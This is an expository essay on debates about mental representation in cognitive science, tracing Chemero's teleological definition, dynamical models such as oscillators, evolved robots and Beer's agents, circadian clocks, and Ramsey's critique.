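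Chemero and Eck object that "not always reliably present" has at least three meanings. Michael Wheeler required the state to have guided behaviour at least once when its target wasn't there. Chemero and Eck think a system could meet this requirement just by misrepresenting things now and then, which would make a great many systems representational. Clark and Rick Grush, writing in the late 1990s, required only a brief gap in contact, as with the reaching arm. But in 1997 Clark had read Haugeland as requiring much more, including "complex imaginings, off-line reflection, and counter-factual reasoning", and had rejected that requirement because it would have excluded the neurons in the rat.

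To distinguish misrepresentation from thinking about something absent, such as one's grandmother, the 1999 paper called a representation *appropriate* at a given moment if its presence isn't the result of a malfunction. The target is absent in both cases, but the representation is inappropriate only in misrepresentation.

### What four oscillators do when the beat stops

Chemero and Eck tested these distinctions on four oscillators, devices that repeat a cycle. Each oscillator receives a rhythmic signal, such as the beat of a metronome, and responds with its own pulses, or "taps." The taps are candidate representations of the beat, and Chemero and Eck examined what happens to them when the signal stops.

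The first is a pendulum. It resembles a child on a swing, whom a parent pushes at only one point in each cycle, so that the child moves without a push for the rest of it. Chemero and Eck describe it with an equation of this form:

d²θ/dt² + β(dθ/dt) + 4π² sin θ = I cos θ

Here θ is the pendulum's angle, β sets the damping, and I is the incoming signal. Multiplying I by cos θ makes the signal's effect depend on where the pendulum is in its swing, which is meant to take the pendulum out of constant causal contact with the signal. When the signal stops, I is zero, and so is the right-hand side. The pendulum keeps moving, but the term 4π² sin θ pulls it back to its own frequency, which for small swings is about one cycle per unit of time. If the beat was a little faster than that, the pendulum's taps immediately start to drift away from it, so the pendulum misrepresents a target that is absent.

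The second is a relaxation oscillator, which builds up voltage and then suddenly fires, much as a neuron does. Chemero and Eck used a standard simplified neuron, the Fitzhugh-Nagumo model:

dv/dt = −v(v − a)(v − 1) − w + I

dw/dt = ε(v − γw)

The voltage v changes quickly, and the recovery variable w changes slowly because ε is small. The constant a, between 0 and 1, acts as a threshold. With w near zero and no signal, v falls back to zero if it is below a, but if it is above a, it rises rapidly towards 1 and the neuron fires. Then w rises and brings v back down. A pulse in the signal I can push v over the threshold, so the neuron fires in time with the beat. In one simulation, a network of forty such neurons separated into three stable groups, which tracked a pattern of two weak beats followed by a strong one.

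When the signal stops, these neurons go quiet at once, since v and w both settle at zero. They keep no trace of the rhythm and respond only to the current input. But they can still be useful. Eck and his colleagues used relaxation oscillators in attempts to make a robotic arm tap along with a beat. Chemero and Eck call constant causal contact "a useful basic case of representation".

The third oscillator, a network of the same neurons with a time delay, is Chemero and Eck's version of an *emulator*. An emulator takes the current state of something and predicts its next state. Clark and Grush's example was a structure in a cat's midbrain that mimics the movement of its forelimb. Signals from the leg show where it was a moment ago, and the emulator estimates where it is now. Chemero and Eck reply that a walking cat repeats the same movement, so old signals are enough to tell where the leg is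 now. Suppose each step takes 600 milliseconds and signals arrive 50 milliseconds late. The leg is now where it was 600 milliseconds ago, and the signal for that position arrived 550 milliseconds ago. A network that holds each signal for 550 milliseconds will therefore give the leg's present position. If the signals stop, the network stops 550 milliseconds later.

This works for the cat but is less convincing for emulators in general. Clark and Grush also used the example of skilled reaching, and a person can reach for a cup somewhere their hand has never been, so there is no earlier cycle to replay. Chemero and Eck say that the emulators in question deal only with repetitive tasks, but they also mention that reaching has predictable dynamics, which isn't the same as repetition. To use those dynamics, an emulator would need some working model of the arm, not just a delay.

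The fourth is an adaptive oscillator, which the psychologist J. Devin McAuley designed to follow the beat in music. A loud enough sound resets its cycle to the start, and if the resets keep coming early or late, it changes its tempo. As its confidence that it has found the beat grows, it responds only to sounds in a narrow window around the next expected beat, which excludes most other notes. When the music stops, it keeps tapping at about the right tempo. Chemero and Eck attribute its success to relying less on the world and more on its own state. Only this one of the four meets the strict demand for decoupling, with an absent target and an appropriate representation. They describe it as neither physically nor neurally plausible.

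Carrying on without the signal is therefore a poor test by itself. The pendulum can carry on but gets the rhythm wrong, and the relaxation oscillator is good enough to help control a robot even though it can't carry on. Chemero and Eck propose replacing the line between coupled and decoupled systems with a spectrum from "Dumb Coupling" to "Fancy Coupling". Under their definition, all four oscillators could be vehicles of representation if they sit between a suitable producer and consumer and have the right function.

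The oscillators show that the demand for decoupling is ambiguous, but not that a strict version of it is wrong. The implausibility of one mechanism is weak evidence against the strict version, because people can keep tapping their feet after the band has stopped, so brains must have some way of doing it. A defender of the strict version can also agree that relaxation oscillators are useful, since something can be useful without being a representation, as a drive shaft is.

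### The choice of a minimal case

The strictest view Chemero considered came from his other dissertation director, Brian Cantwell Smith. In 1996 Smith distinguished *registration*, which is genuine representation, from *effective tracking*. A frog that follows a fly only while the fly is causally affecting it is tracking the fly. The frog registers the fly if it can maintain its grasp of the fly's position through a break in contact, for instance when the fly briefly goes out of sight and the frog picks it up again as the same fly. By this standard, neither the signal in the frog's retina nor the angle of the governor's arms is a representation.

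Chemero thought this was too strict, since it would reclassify many of the states that cognitive scientists call representations as mere tracking. He made a similar complaint in *Representation and “reliable presence”*, an essay for a special issue on a "New Computationalism", arguing that definitions based on decoupling were revisionist and would alienate many of the movement's potential allies. So he was recommending a teleological definition both to people who wanted to rebuild computational theories of the mind and to people who wanted to get rid of representations.

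Chemero gave two reasons for not making emulators his target. First, he argued that they were essentially traditional representations with a delay, as the oscillators were meant to show. Second, he argued that Grush had designed them to represent parts of the agent's own body, such as a reaching arm, so it was unclear how they could come to represent anything in the environment.

Arthur Markman and Eric Dietrich gave one of the more permissive definitions. They counted as representations what they called *mediating states*, roughly any internal states of a cognitive system that carry information and come between its inputs and its behavior. Chemero treated this as a liberal version of the traditional notion. It doesn't require the producer and consumer to fit each other, or the state to have variants. The rotation of a drive shaft carries information about the engine and comes between it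 and the wheels, so almost the only reason to exclude it is that a car isn't a cognitive system.

Neither extreme was much use for arguing about whether minds need representations. If every mediating state counts, it is hard to imagine a model of behaviour without representations, which leaves the sceptic almost no case. If only decouplable states count, scepticism is too easy to defend. Chemero and Eck observed that even most connectionist networks, the neural networks of that period, would then contain no representations, and anti-representationalism would be "fairly timid". They cited the philosopher Richard Rorty's view that representationalism runs through our whole culture, and they thought that rejecting it ought to be hard. Their definition, which they called "moderately liberal", was the traditional notion that most of the field already accepted. By 2009 Chemero was using it as the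 minimal case to argue against in his book.

That is a good reason for choosing a target, but the choice affects the result. Under Smith's definition, van Gelder would have been right about the governor. The choice also only partly helps the sceptic. If a system has no representations even in Chemero's moderately liberal sense, it presumably has none in Smith's stricter sense either. But an argument that the label "representation" explains nothing about a governor's arms doesn't carry over in the same way to states that meet Smith's definition. A state that keeps the beat after the music stops might explain something that the arms don't.

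## Whether such states explain anything, 2000 to 2011

Even if the angle of a governor's arms represents the engine's speed, it is unclear what anyone learns from knowing that. An engineer with van Gelder's equations can already predict how the arms, valve and engine will behave from any starting point. Chemero raised this problem in a 2000 paper, in which he complained that arguments for anti-representationalism often lacked detail and tried to supply it.

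### The dynamical stance

The ontological thesis, that cognitive systems contain no representations, is hard to defend under Chemero's definition. If a steam engine has a state that meets the definition, brains presumably have a great many. Chemero said he was relying on the assumptions that define the debate. Someone who accepts Brian Cantwell Smith's stricter definition can keep the thesis.

The epistemological thesis is about what good explanations must mention, so it could be true even if brains are full of representations. Chemero called the corresponding approach the *dynamical stance*, which echoes Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a chess program predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win, whatever happens inside it. Taking the dynamical stance means explaining a system in dynamical terms and leaving out representations,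 even if the system contains some.

The case for doing so is that the representational description seems to come too late to be useful. Before anyone can say that the arms' angle represents the engine's speed, they have to know what moves the arms and how the valve responds. The equations give both exactly, and more. For example, if an engineer replaces half-metre arms with metre-long ones, the equation for the arms' steady angle implies that they will start to rise at about 30 turns a minute instead of 42. Neither number can be derived from the statement that the angle represents the speed, since that is true of both governors.

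The equations describe how the governor behaves but leave out what it is for. If someone fits the linkage backwards, so that the valve opens as the arms rise, the engine runs out of control. A slightly different pair of equations describes this just as well, without indicating that the governor has failed. We can fill this gap without mentioning representations, by adding that the governor is there to keep the speed steady. A defender of representations therefore has to show that a state's *standing for* something explains more than the equations and the device's purpose do together.

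Markman and Dietrich assumed that proponents of the newer approaches to cognition all agreed that it requires mediating states. Chemero (2001), in *Dynamical explanation and mental representations*, replied that this was false of the dynamical approach, because many of the people working on it were anti-representationalists.

### Robots with evolved eyes

The robots evolved at the University of Sussex are a better test than a governor, which has few parts and was designed by a person. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes a robot 15 centimetres across that hung from a movable frame in a dark arena. It had a camera, but its control network received only the average brightness of up to three circular patches of the image. The researchers evolved the size and position of these patches together with the network's wiring.

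Each unit in the network added up its excitatory inputs, plus some random noise. If the total was x, the unit's output was 0 for x below 0, x/2 for x between 0 and 2, and 1 above that. Other connections could switch a unit off completely. The researchers tested 30 controllers in each generation, which took about an hour and a half, and let the better ones breed. To select controllers that could find a small white target on a wall, they used this score:

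E = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀)

Here each d is the robot's distance from the target at one of 20 moments during a trial. Each controller was scored from four different starting directions, and its fitness was the worst of the four scores. The score rewards being near the target but doesn't specify how to get there.

The researchers began with controllers that had evolved to approach a much larger target. Within six generations, one controller could find the small target from a wide range of starting points. It also followed a white cylinder that they pushed around the arena, although no controller had evolved with a moving target.

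Harvey and colleagues then worked out how it did this. The controller used only two of its three patches. When both were dark, the robot turned on the spot. When the first was bright, the robot drove straight ahead, and when the first was dark and the second fairly bright, it drove in a circle. If a moving target slipped out of the first patch, the robot turned until the target was back in it. One unit, which should have carried touch signals, produced only noise because of a software error. The evolved controller used this noise to drive the feedback loops that turned the robot.

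This account explains the robot's success, including with the cylinder, in terms of brightness, feedback loops and movement, without mentioning representations. Yet some of the activity between the visual inputs and the motors arguably meets Chemero's definition. The robot is thus a good example of what Chemero had in mind, a system that has representations but can be explained satisfactorily without referring to them.

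A second experiment is harder for him. Harvey and colleagues put a white triangle and a white rectangle on the same wall and rewarded robots for approaching the triangle but not the rectangle. After about 15 generations, a controller succeeded from each of four starting positions. It drove the robot straight when its second patch was bright and its first was dark, and turned it when both were bright. Near the rectangle, both patches became bright, so the robot turned away. Near the triangle, the first patch sometimes became bright, but the triangle's shape meant that a small turn made it dark again, and the robot kept going.

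The robot often fixed on an edge of the rectangle and drove towards it before turning away. By Chemero's definition, one could say that its network briefly misrepresented the edge as the triangle, since driving straight ahead was appropriate only if the triangle was there. The approach was a mistake under the researchers' scoring rule, and the layout of the patches explains why it happened. The word "misrepresented" is a natural, brief way to summarise these two facts, but it adds nothing to them.

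Dave Cliff, one of the three researchers, was more suspicious of representations than Chemero was. In *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, Cliff and Noble argued that the representations an outside observer ascribes to an evolved visual system may be illusory, or at best placeholders for causes that nobody has yet identified. The robots fit this view well, because their designers identified the causes. This doesn't settle whether such placeholders are dispensable in a system with billions of neurons.

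### Telling circles from diamonds

Randall Beer wanted a dynamical explanation of something closer to thinking than turning towards something bright, so he evolved simulated agents that had to categorize objects. In his 2003 study, a circle or diamond falls towards an agent that can move only left or right. The agent has to get under circles and away from diamonds. *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik, 2011) describes the model and Beer's analysis in detail.

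The agent's network has 14 neurons, of which seven receive sensory input, five are interneurons and two drive the motors. The state s of each neuron follows an equation of the form

τ(ds/dt) = −s + (input to the neuron)

so that a neuron drifts towards whatever its current input calls for, more slowly if the time constant τ is larger. The agent's horizontal position x and the object's height y change as follows:

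dx/dt = 5[σ(s₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(s₁₄ + θ₁₄)]

dy/dt = −3

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and each θ is a constant that evolution has set. If the two motor neurons' outputs are 0.9 and 0.4, the agent moves sideways by 2.5 units while the object falls by 3. The movement changes what the agent senses, which changes the neurons' activity and therefore the agent's next movement.

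As the object fell, the best agents moved from side to side beneath it before settling under it or off to one side, a behaviour Beer hadn't built in. To explain this, Beer calculated, for each position the object could have relative to the agent, the sideways velocity the agent would settle into if the object stayed there. In some regions the agent would move towards the object and in others away from it. Because neurons take time to respond, an agent that crosses a region quickly overshoots, while one that lingers reverses direction. The regions are laid out differently for circles and diamonds, so the same kind of scanning brings the agent under one shape and away from the other. Beer also calculated how much each interneuron contributed. Four of the five mattered, and their contributions added up to roughly the whole pattern.

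Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called this analysis a tour de force. He also noted that it mattered because sorting objects into kinds looks like a task that calls for a more traditional explanation. Such an explanation would have one stage that detects the shape and another that chooses a response.

It is hard to say whether any of the agent's internal states meets Chemero's definition. The interneurons' joint activity seems to, since it lies between sensors and motors that evolved together, it varies with the object, and its function is presumably to make the agent's movement suit the object's shape and position. But calling this activity a representation *of a circle* would be misleading, because at any moment it depends on the object's position and the agent's recent movements as well as on shape. The distinction between circles and diamonds is easiest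 to see in where the agent ends up, which is not an internal state.

Beer and Paul Williams later took a different approach, using information theory to trace what the states of an evolved agent have to do with the objects around it. The basic measure is mutual information. For an object's shape S and a neuron's activity A, it is

I(S; A) = Σ p(s, a) log₂[p(s, a) / (p(s)p(a))]

where the sum runs over every combination of shape and activity. If circles and diamonds are equally common and the activity always reveals which is falling, the mutual information is one bit. If guesses based on the activity are right nine times in ten for each shape, it is about 0.53 bits. Repeating the calculation for each neuron and each moment shows where the information is and when it gets there.

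Williams and Beer's agent had to compare the sizes of two objects that fell one after the other. This is closer to Smith's idea of representation, because something has to preserve the first object's size after that object has gone. That could be a neuron or the agent's position, which can also carry a trace of what the agent did earlier. A high value of I doesn't show that the agent uses the information or that the state has the function of carrying it. The measure therefore doesn't answer the central question of Beer's later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, which asked under what conditions we would want to say that an internal state of such a system represents.

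### Parts as well as equations

Zednik uses Beer's agent to dispute a common view of dynamical explanation, which he attributes to Chemero among others. On this view, a dynamical explanation works like Newton's explanation of the moon's orbit, where one deduces what happens from a law and some initial conditions. A *mechanistic* explanation instead describes a system's parts, what each does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour.

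Zednik argues that Beer's explanation is mechanistic. The mechanism's two main parts are the agent's embodied brain and its environment. Beer describes how each affects the other, then breaks the embodied brain down into neurons. Zednik thinks equations can describe mechanisms as well as laws, so the explanation can be mechanistic even though its mathematics looks like a law.

Another of his examples concerns infants who have repeatedly found a toy at place A. Between about 7 and 12 months, they tend to go on reaching for A even after seeing someone hide the toy at B. Esther Thelen and colleagues explained this with an equation for activity in a map of possible reaches. The input to the map is

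S = S_task + S_specific + S_memory

where the terms stand for the unchanging layout of the task, the hiding of the toy on this occasion, and a trace of earlier reaches. If the trace is strong enough, the infant reaches for A. Zednik points out that this divides reaching into simpler processes, as a mechanistic explanation should, and that Thelen's group hoped to find where in the brain they occur.

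This weakens the contrast between dynamical and traditional explanations. Zednik says such explanations may allow what Chemero and Michael Silberstein had called "representation hunting". Once an explanation gives different jobs to different parts, one can ask whether any part's job is to represent something. The memory trace is an obvious candidate, but Zednik's argument doesn't establish that there will always be one. One of the two parts in Beer's mechanism is the environment, which does its job without representing anything.

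### What to look for next

Chemero acknowledged a potentially serious difficulty for the epistemological thesis. Scientists want a theory to suggest new experiments as well as fit existing results. Someone who thinks a rat has an internal map can ask where in its brain the map is, what it leaves out, and how the rat updates it in the dark. Having one set of equations for rats and another for governors doesn't obviously suggest any further experiments.

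He compared this with a dispute in physics around 1900. Ernst Mach thought that physics should describe relations among observable quantities as economically as possible, and he saw no need for atoms. Ludwig Boltzmann defended them, in part because he thought physicists needed the atomic picture to develop their theories. For example, the law pV = nRT relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without assuming atoms. But when James Clerk Maxwell pictured a gas as colliding particles, he worked out that its viscosity shouldn't depend on its density. This surprised him so much that he tested it. His experiments confirmed the result, which pV = nRT would not have led him to look for.

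The comparison is awkward for Chemero because atoms turned out to exist and physicists still refer to them. His position is in one way stranger than Mach's, as if Mach had accepted that atoms exist but said that physics could do without them. But atoms explain why the gas laws hold and when they fail, while saying that a governor's arms represent the engine's speed doesn't explain why van Gelder's equations hold. To benefit from the comparison, a defender of representations would need cases in which representations play an explanatory role closer to the one atoms play for gases.

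Chemero's answer was that a dynamical model can itself guide discovery if it applies widely enough. His main example was a model of finger-wagging that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People can wag their two index fingers slowly in either of two steady patterns, one in which the fingers mirror each other and one in which they move in parallel like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the parallel pattern breaks down and the fingers switch to the mirrored one. If φ is the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles, then

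dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are solutions, since the right-hand side is zero at φ = 0 (mirrored) and at φ = π (parallel). A pattern is stable if φ returns to it after a small nudge. Near 0, the nudge shrinks at a rate a + 4b, so the mirrored pattern is always stable. Near π, it shrinks at a rate 4b − a, which is positive only while b/a is above 0.25. Below that, the nudge grows and the fingers switch to the mirrored pattern. Slowing down again doesn't bring the parallel pattern back, because the mirrored pattern is still stable.

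Researchers added one term to this equation for differences between the two limbs and another for random noise, then applied it to learning, handedness, speech, brain activity, and people who coordinate their movements with one another. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011) list these developments in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science* and see them as a textbook case of one model unifying apparently unrelated phenomena.

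This answers the difficulty for rhythmic coordination, where the equation led to experiments that could be designed without the idea of representation. It is less clear whether it does so elsewhere. Some of the work on the list examines how attention or understanding a sentence changes the way people move, without explaining attention or understanding. Zednik also raises a familiar objection, that the equation merely describes what fingers do. It applies to fingers because they behave like coupled oscillators, but it can't be used to work out which other systems will, or why, whereas an account of the nerves and muscles might be.

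### A worm with one nose

From the early 2000s, the philosopher Pete Mandik used simulated creatures to argue that representations best explain even very simple behaviour. In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin deliberately followed sceptics such as Beer in starting with the simplest cases, but reached the opposite conclusion.

Mandik and colleagues' main case is *chemotaxis*, movement guided by a chemical, as when a worm crawls towards food. A creature with a sensor on each side can steer by turning towards the stronger signal. A creature with only one sensor gets the same signal whether the food is to its left or its right. It can find out only by moving and comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, so it needs some kind of memory. Mandik and colleagues compare the creature to a person in thick fog who notices that the fog was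 thicker a minute earlier and concludes that they are walking out of it.

The nematode *C. elegans* seems to be in this position. It has four chemical sensors, but worms without the two in the tail still find their way. The two in the head are very close together, and on a flat dish the worm lies on its side, so both sensors are at about the same concentration. Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery modelled the worm with a network of five neurons, which they trained by computer to climb a chemical gradient. They then extracted a rule from it:

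rate of turning = b + c₀C + c₁(dC/dt) + c₂(d²C/dt²) + …

Here C is the concentration at the worm's head, b is a built-in tendency to turn, and the other constants come from the trained network. Mandik and colleagues say that such work at best partly explains how the worm's actual nervous system controls its movement, even though the rule looks like an ideal example for the dynamical stance.

They have a point, because something in the worm has to supply dC/dt. The simplest possibility is a state m that follows the concentration with a delay:

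dm/dt = (C − m)/τ

If the concentration is rising steadily by 3 units a second and τ is 2 seconds, m settles 6 units behind C. The difference C − m is then proportional to the rate of change, and the worm can use it to steer. We can naturally call m a memory of the recent concentration. This description explains why a one-sensor creature needs such a state and a two-sensor creature doesn't, whatever each is made of, and a biologist can use it to decide what to look for.

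Chemero could accept all this and point out that m has its own equation. m is also hardly a memory in the ordinary sense, since it decays if the chemical disappears, much as a delayed signal dies out in one of Chemero and Eck's oscillators. Still, Mandik's argument does better than the bare claim that a state represents something, because Mandik starts with the information a task requires and uses it to predict what kind of state must be there. Chemero's opponents said his approach lacked this sort of guidance.

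### Governors again, and clocks in the dark

Chemero challenged others to say what a representational account of the governor adds once we have the equations. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, endorses Nielsen's 2010 answer, which relied on the rearranged form of van Gelder's equation that gives the engine's exact speed. Bechtel concludes that the equation is itself an account of what the arms represent, so the dynamical and representational explanations are compatible.

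He adds that the angle by itself is ambiguous, because the arms pass through the same angle while rising, when the valve is closing, and while falling, when it is opening. This is true of the valve's movement. If u(θ) is how far open the valve is, then du/dt = u′(θ)(dθ/dt), which depends on the arms' velocity. But how much steam gets through at a given moment depends on u, which the angle alone determines.

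Nielsen's answer shows that we can accept both descriptions without showing that we need both. If the representational account is the same equation rearranged, it can't predict anything that the original didn't, which is roughly what Chemero had claimed.

Bechtel has a more general argument, which draws on engineers' distinction between a *controller* and the *plant* it regulates. A controller has to respond to conditions in or around the plant, so it must have and use internal states that carry information about those conditions. Bechtel thinks this is what representations are. Haselager and colleagues suggested that representations in the governor might be useful only to the person studying it. Bechtel replies that the valve needs the information whether or not anyone is studying the governor. He says his account agrees with Chemero's definition, but he drops the appeal to history, so a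 controller would contain representations even if it had evolved by chance.

His main example is the circadian clock, the process that keeps living things on a roughly 24-hour cycle. Chipmunks forage at the times of day when they can best avoid predators, and some bacteria fix nitrogen at night. Many such rhythms continue without light or changes in temperature to indicate the time. In mammals, the main clock is in a small region at the base of the brain. Animals lose their rhythms if researchers destroy this region, and regain them with a transplant.

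Work on fruit flies showed how such a clock could run. A gene called *per* produces messenger RNA, from which the cell makes a protein, PER. The protein moves into the nucleus and suppresses the gene, so the cell makes less PER. As PER breaks down, the gene becomes active again and the cycle restarts. PER levels peak about eight hours after RNA levels. Flies with different mutations of *per* have shorter cycles, longer cycles or none.

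The usual objection about the governor doesn't apply to the clock, because the clock can keep working without the daylight that sets it. Bechtel concludes that organisms represent the time of day and use that representation to control what they do. He adds that a clock must have been coupled to the outside world at some point to represent anything in it.

Stepp and colleagues weren't persuaded. They point out that circadian rhythms in constant conditions often fade, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly, in species as different as plants, bacteria and pigeons. They argue that anyone who explains the rhythms by an internal representation has to explain why it deteriorates. They also offer an alternative, *strong anticipation*, in which one system runs ahead of another without containing a model of it:

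dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

Here x is the cycle of light and dark, and y is a rhythm in the organism. The functions f and g describe how each behaves by itself, and k is the strength of the connection. The term in brackets compares the light now with the organism's state a time τ ago. It is zero when y(t − τ) = x(t), which means that the organism's state now matches the light a time τ from now. If the two systems are suitably matched, y therefore settles into running ahead of x.

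In simulations, Stepp and colleagues let a simple oscillating system drive a more complicated one, then replaced the driving signal with a constant to imitate permanent darkness. One value of k reproduced an abrupt loss of rhythm, and another reproduced a gradual loss. Switching to a driver with different timing produced an adjustment period like jet lag. Several driven systems with different delays kept different times and drifted apart once the driver stopped, as rhythms in an animal's body can.

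These results show that a few equations can account for many features of circadian rhythms, but not that clocks contain no representations. By Chemero's own definition, y probably is one if it has the function of suiting the organism's behaviour to the time of day. The fading isn't much of an objection either, since an unwound watch still tells the time until it stops. Biologists also clearly need the mechanism for some purposes. No part of the model of strong anticipation corresponds specifically to the *per* gene, so the model can't predict what a mutation in that gene will do.

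However, the chemistry of the *per* mechanism provides most of the explanation. Describing the mechanism as representing the time of day helps explain why the chemistry is useful to the fly, and why a fly in permanent darkness can be active at the wrong hour. This contribution is real but modest, and it doesn't show that clocks have much in common with thought. Morgan argues in *Synthese* that even if states whose structure mirrors the world are genuine representations, they aren't distinctively mental, because plants have them too. Explaining how people remember past events or imagine absent things would then require a richer notion of representation.

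## Critics who find the test too permissive, and their repairs, 1997 to 2021

Chemero thought that a state could represent something without explaining anything. William Ramsey had raised the worry about explanation in 1997, before Chemero published his definition, but drew a different lesson from it. He concluded that explanations of connectionist networks would lose nothing if people stopped describing the hidden units, or the weights between them, as representations.

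In *The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (2003), Barbara Von Eckardt replied that representations might be needed for a *possible* explanation or for the *true* one. A possible explanation of a connectionist network doesn't need them, but the same is true of theories that treat the mind as an ordinary computer. Von Eckardt thought it quite likely that the true explanations do need them, though the form of an explanation alone can't show this.

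By 2007 Ramsey had stopped relying on whether an explanation could leave out representations. In *Demands on a representational theory* he grants that one can always describe a system in terms of physics alone, even if it is full of real representations. By his reasoning, the lack of representations in van Gelder's equations for the steam-engine governor can't show that the governor has none. Being able to describe something in representational terms doesn't show that it has representations either, since one can say that a rock acts on the belief that it should sit very still.

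### The job description challenge

Ramsey thinks that "representation" names a job, so anyone who says that a brain or a network contains representations has to explain what its states do that amounts to representing. He calls this the *job description challenge*. To illustrate it, he imagines someone who claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how the pump works, says only that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move something from one place to another, so this person's theory is really about sponges.

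Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, gives a similar example. If a kidney specialist said that kidneys use representations to filter blood, we would ask how. If the specialist then described hormones and filtering tubes, we could reply that this explains the filtering well, but that nothing in it sounds like representing.

A theorist can fail the challenge in two ways. The first is to leave the job unexplained, for instance by assuming an inner reader who understands the representations. The second is to describe the job in ordinary causal terms, but so loosely that many other kinds of things also do it. Ramsey thinks the older, "classical" theories in cognitive science avoid both failures. These theories treat thinking as a computer's manipulation of symbols, and their programs contain models of the things being reasoned about. He thinks connectionist theories mostly fail in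 the second way.

Those theories often rely on what Ramsey calls the *receptor* notion of representation. A cell that reliably becomes active when there is an edge in view represents edges, according to this notion, and a hidden unit represents whatever reliably activates it. His argument against it goes roughly like this:

1. Representing is a job, and a state is a representation only if it does that job.
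2. To do the job, a state must be about something, and what it is about must be relevant to how the system uses it.
3. A typical hidden unit becomes active when certain inputs arrive, and passes activation on.
4. Many things that represent nothing work in the same way. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge.
5. So this role gives us no reason to call the hidden unit a representation. It is a causal relay.

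The second and third steps are open to question. Frances Egan rejects the second. Several of Ramsey's critics reject the third, because they think that trained hidden units do something more like mapping. Researchers also often say that a network's weights "tacitly" represent what it has learned. Ramsey replies that the weights merely dispose the network to settle into certain patterns of activity, and that all sorts of physical things have dispositions. Morgan objects that the symbols in an ordinary computer may be scattered all over its memory, and that they too count as particular symbols only because of how the processor reads them.

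Ramsey also objects that the claim that minds use representations was supposed to be an interesting hypothesis that might be false, but under the receptor notion it is nearly impossible to think of a mechanism that would falsify it. A theory of some mental capacity that did without representations would presumably describe a mechanism whose internal parts go into particular states when particular inputs arrive. The receptor notion counts those states as representations, so the theory would be representational after all.

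Ramsey compares this with the history of astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, solid spheres carried the stars around the Earth and kept them in formation. In Copernicus's system, the Earth turned instead, so nothing needed to carry the stars, but he and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists have kept representations in much the same way.

Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, suggests that people stretch the word "representation" because many define cognition as whatever involves representations. A network whose units represent nothing then wouldn't count as a model of cognition. The people who build such networks want them to count, so they apply the word to anything that the input activates and that plays some part in the processing. The representational theory of mind is thus turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind",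 which Ramsey calls vacuous. He would instead define cognitive science by what it tries to explain. Brain processes that store memories would then be cognitive whether or not they involve representations, and those that regulate a normal heartbeat would not be, unless we found good scientific reasons to include them.

This is partly a guess about motives, and a researcher with a bad motive for calling a unit a representation could still be right about it. But the remedy seems sensible even for people who disagree with Ramsey about networks, because researchers would no longer have to find representations in a theory of memory for it to count as cognitive.

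### What the argument defeats

If the argument works, the use criterion fails as a definition, because any causal relay meets it. A defender can still use "representation" as a technical term for relays, but only without the expectations that usually come with the word.

However, Ramsey does not dispute that use is a necessary condition. He agrees with the American philosopher Charles Peirce that a thing represents only by being of use in a certain way, and objects only that relays aren't of use in that way. An experiment showing that nothing in a system uses a state would therefore still count against calling that state a representation.

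Chemero's definition is harder to assess. It also requires that the producer and consumer came to fit each other over their history, that the state has a function, and that it belongs to a family of related states. These requirements exclude at least some relays, but they seem to admit adrenaline. Adrenal glands and hearts evolved together, adrenaline has the function of preparing the heart and muscles for danger, and more of it suits situations that demand more exertion. Ramsey objects to Millikan's theory, from which Chemero adapted his definition, because she seems to allow that the flow of adrenaline is at least something like a representation. He also thinks she never makes clear what it means for one part of a body to "consume" a representation. A person who reads a warning sign treats it as indicating danger, but it isn't obvious what a heart would have to do to treat adrenaline that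 way.

Still, adrenaline isn't quite like a firing pin. Someone who mistakes a garden hose for a snake has a racing heart but no danger to run from, and a biologist can call the adrenaline a false alarm. Ramsey says people expect representations to explain this kind of mistake, so his argument does less damage to Chemero's definition than to the use criterion. It does show that a state can meet the definition even when calling it a "representation" adds very little to an account of how it works, as Chemero himself had said.

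Ramsey and Chemero therefore disagree mostly about whether to withhold the word "representation". Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, sides with Ramsey and explicitly rejects Chemero's separation of the two questions. He holds that explaining a capacity means describing the mechanism responsible for it, so an accurate explanation mentions a representation if, and only if, the representation is a working part of that mechanism. This follows if all explanations in cognitive science describe mechanisms, but Chemero has no reason to grant that they do.

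### Function, correlation and content

Ramsey thinks that once scientists have shown that a state does a representational job, they can leave it to philosophers to explain where its content comes from. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that most of the states in question have no content to explain. They are enactivists, who hold that the mind consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. In their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they defend a strong version of this view, on which basic forms of cognition involve no content.

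Most attempts to explain content in scientific terms start from correlation, such as that between a tree's rings and its age, and then add biological function. Hutto and Myin, in a passage quoted in Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, deny that correlation and function are enough, and they call this the *hard problem of content*. Their reasoning is roughly that a state with content has to be correct or incorrect, and a correlation is neither. A device with the function of responding to a correlation can fail, but a diseased heart also fails, and nothing about it is false. On this view, when a frog swallows a pellet, its mechanism has responded to the wrong sort of thing but has not represented anything falsely.

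The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answered Hutto and Myin in a blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*. They complain that theories like Millikan's fail to capture reference, truth and inference as we find them in language. Piccinini replies that, even if this is so, nothing follows about whether cognition involves representations, unless one also assumes that only language-like states are genuine representations. With that assumption, he says, the dispute is "merely verbal". Hutto and Myin object to cognitive scientists calling certain states representations, but everyone could call them "schmepresentations" and continue as before. He also thinks the argument proves too much, because Hutto and Myin accept that thinking in language has content, so they too need a scientific account of content, which their own reasoning rules out.

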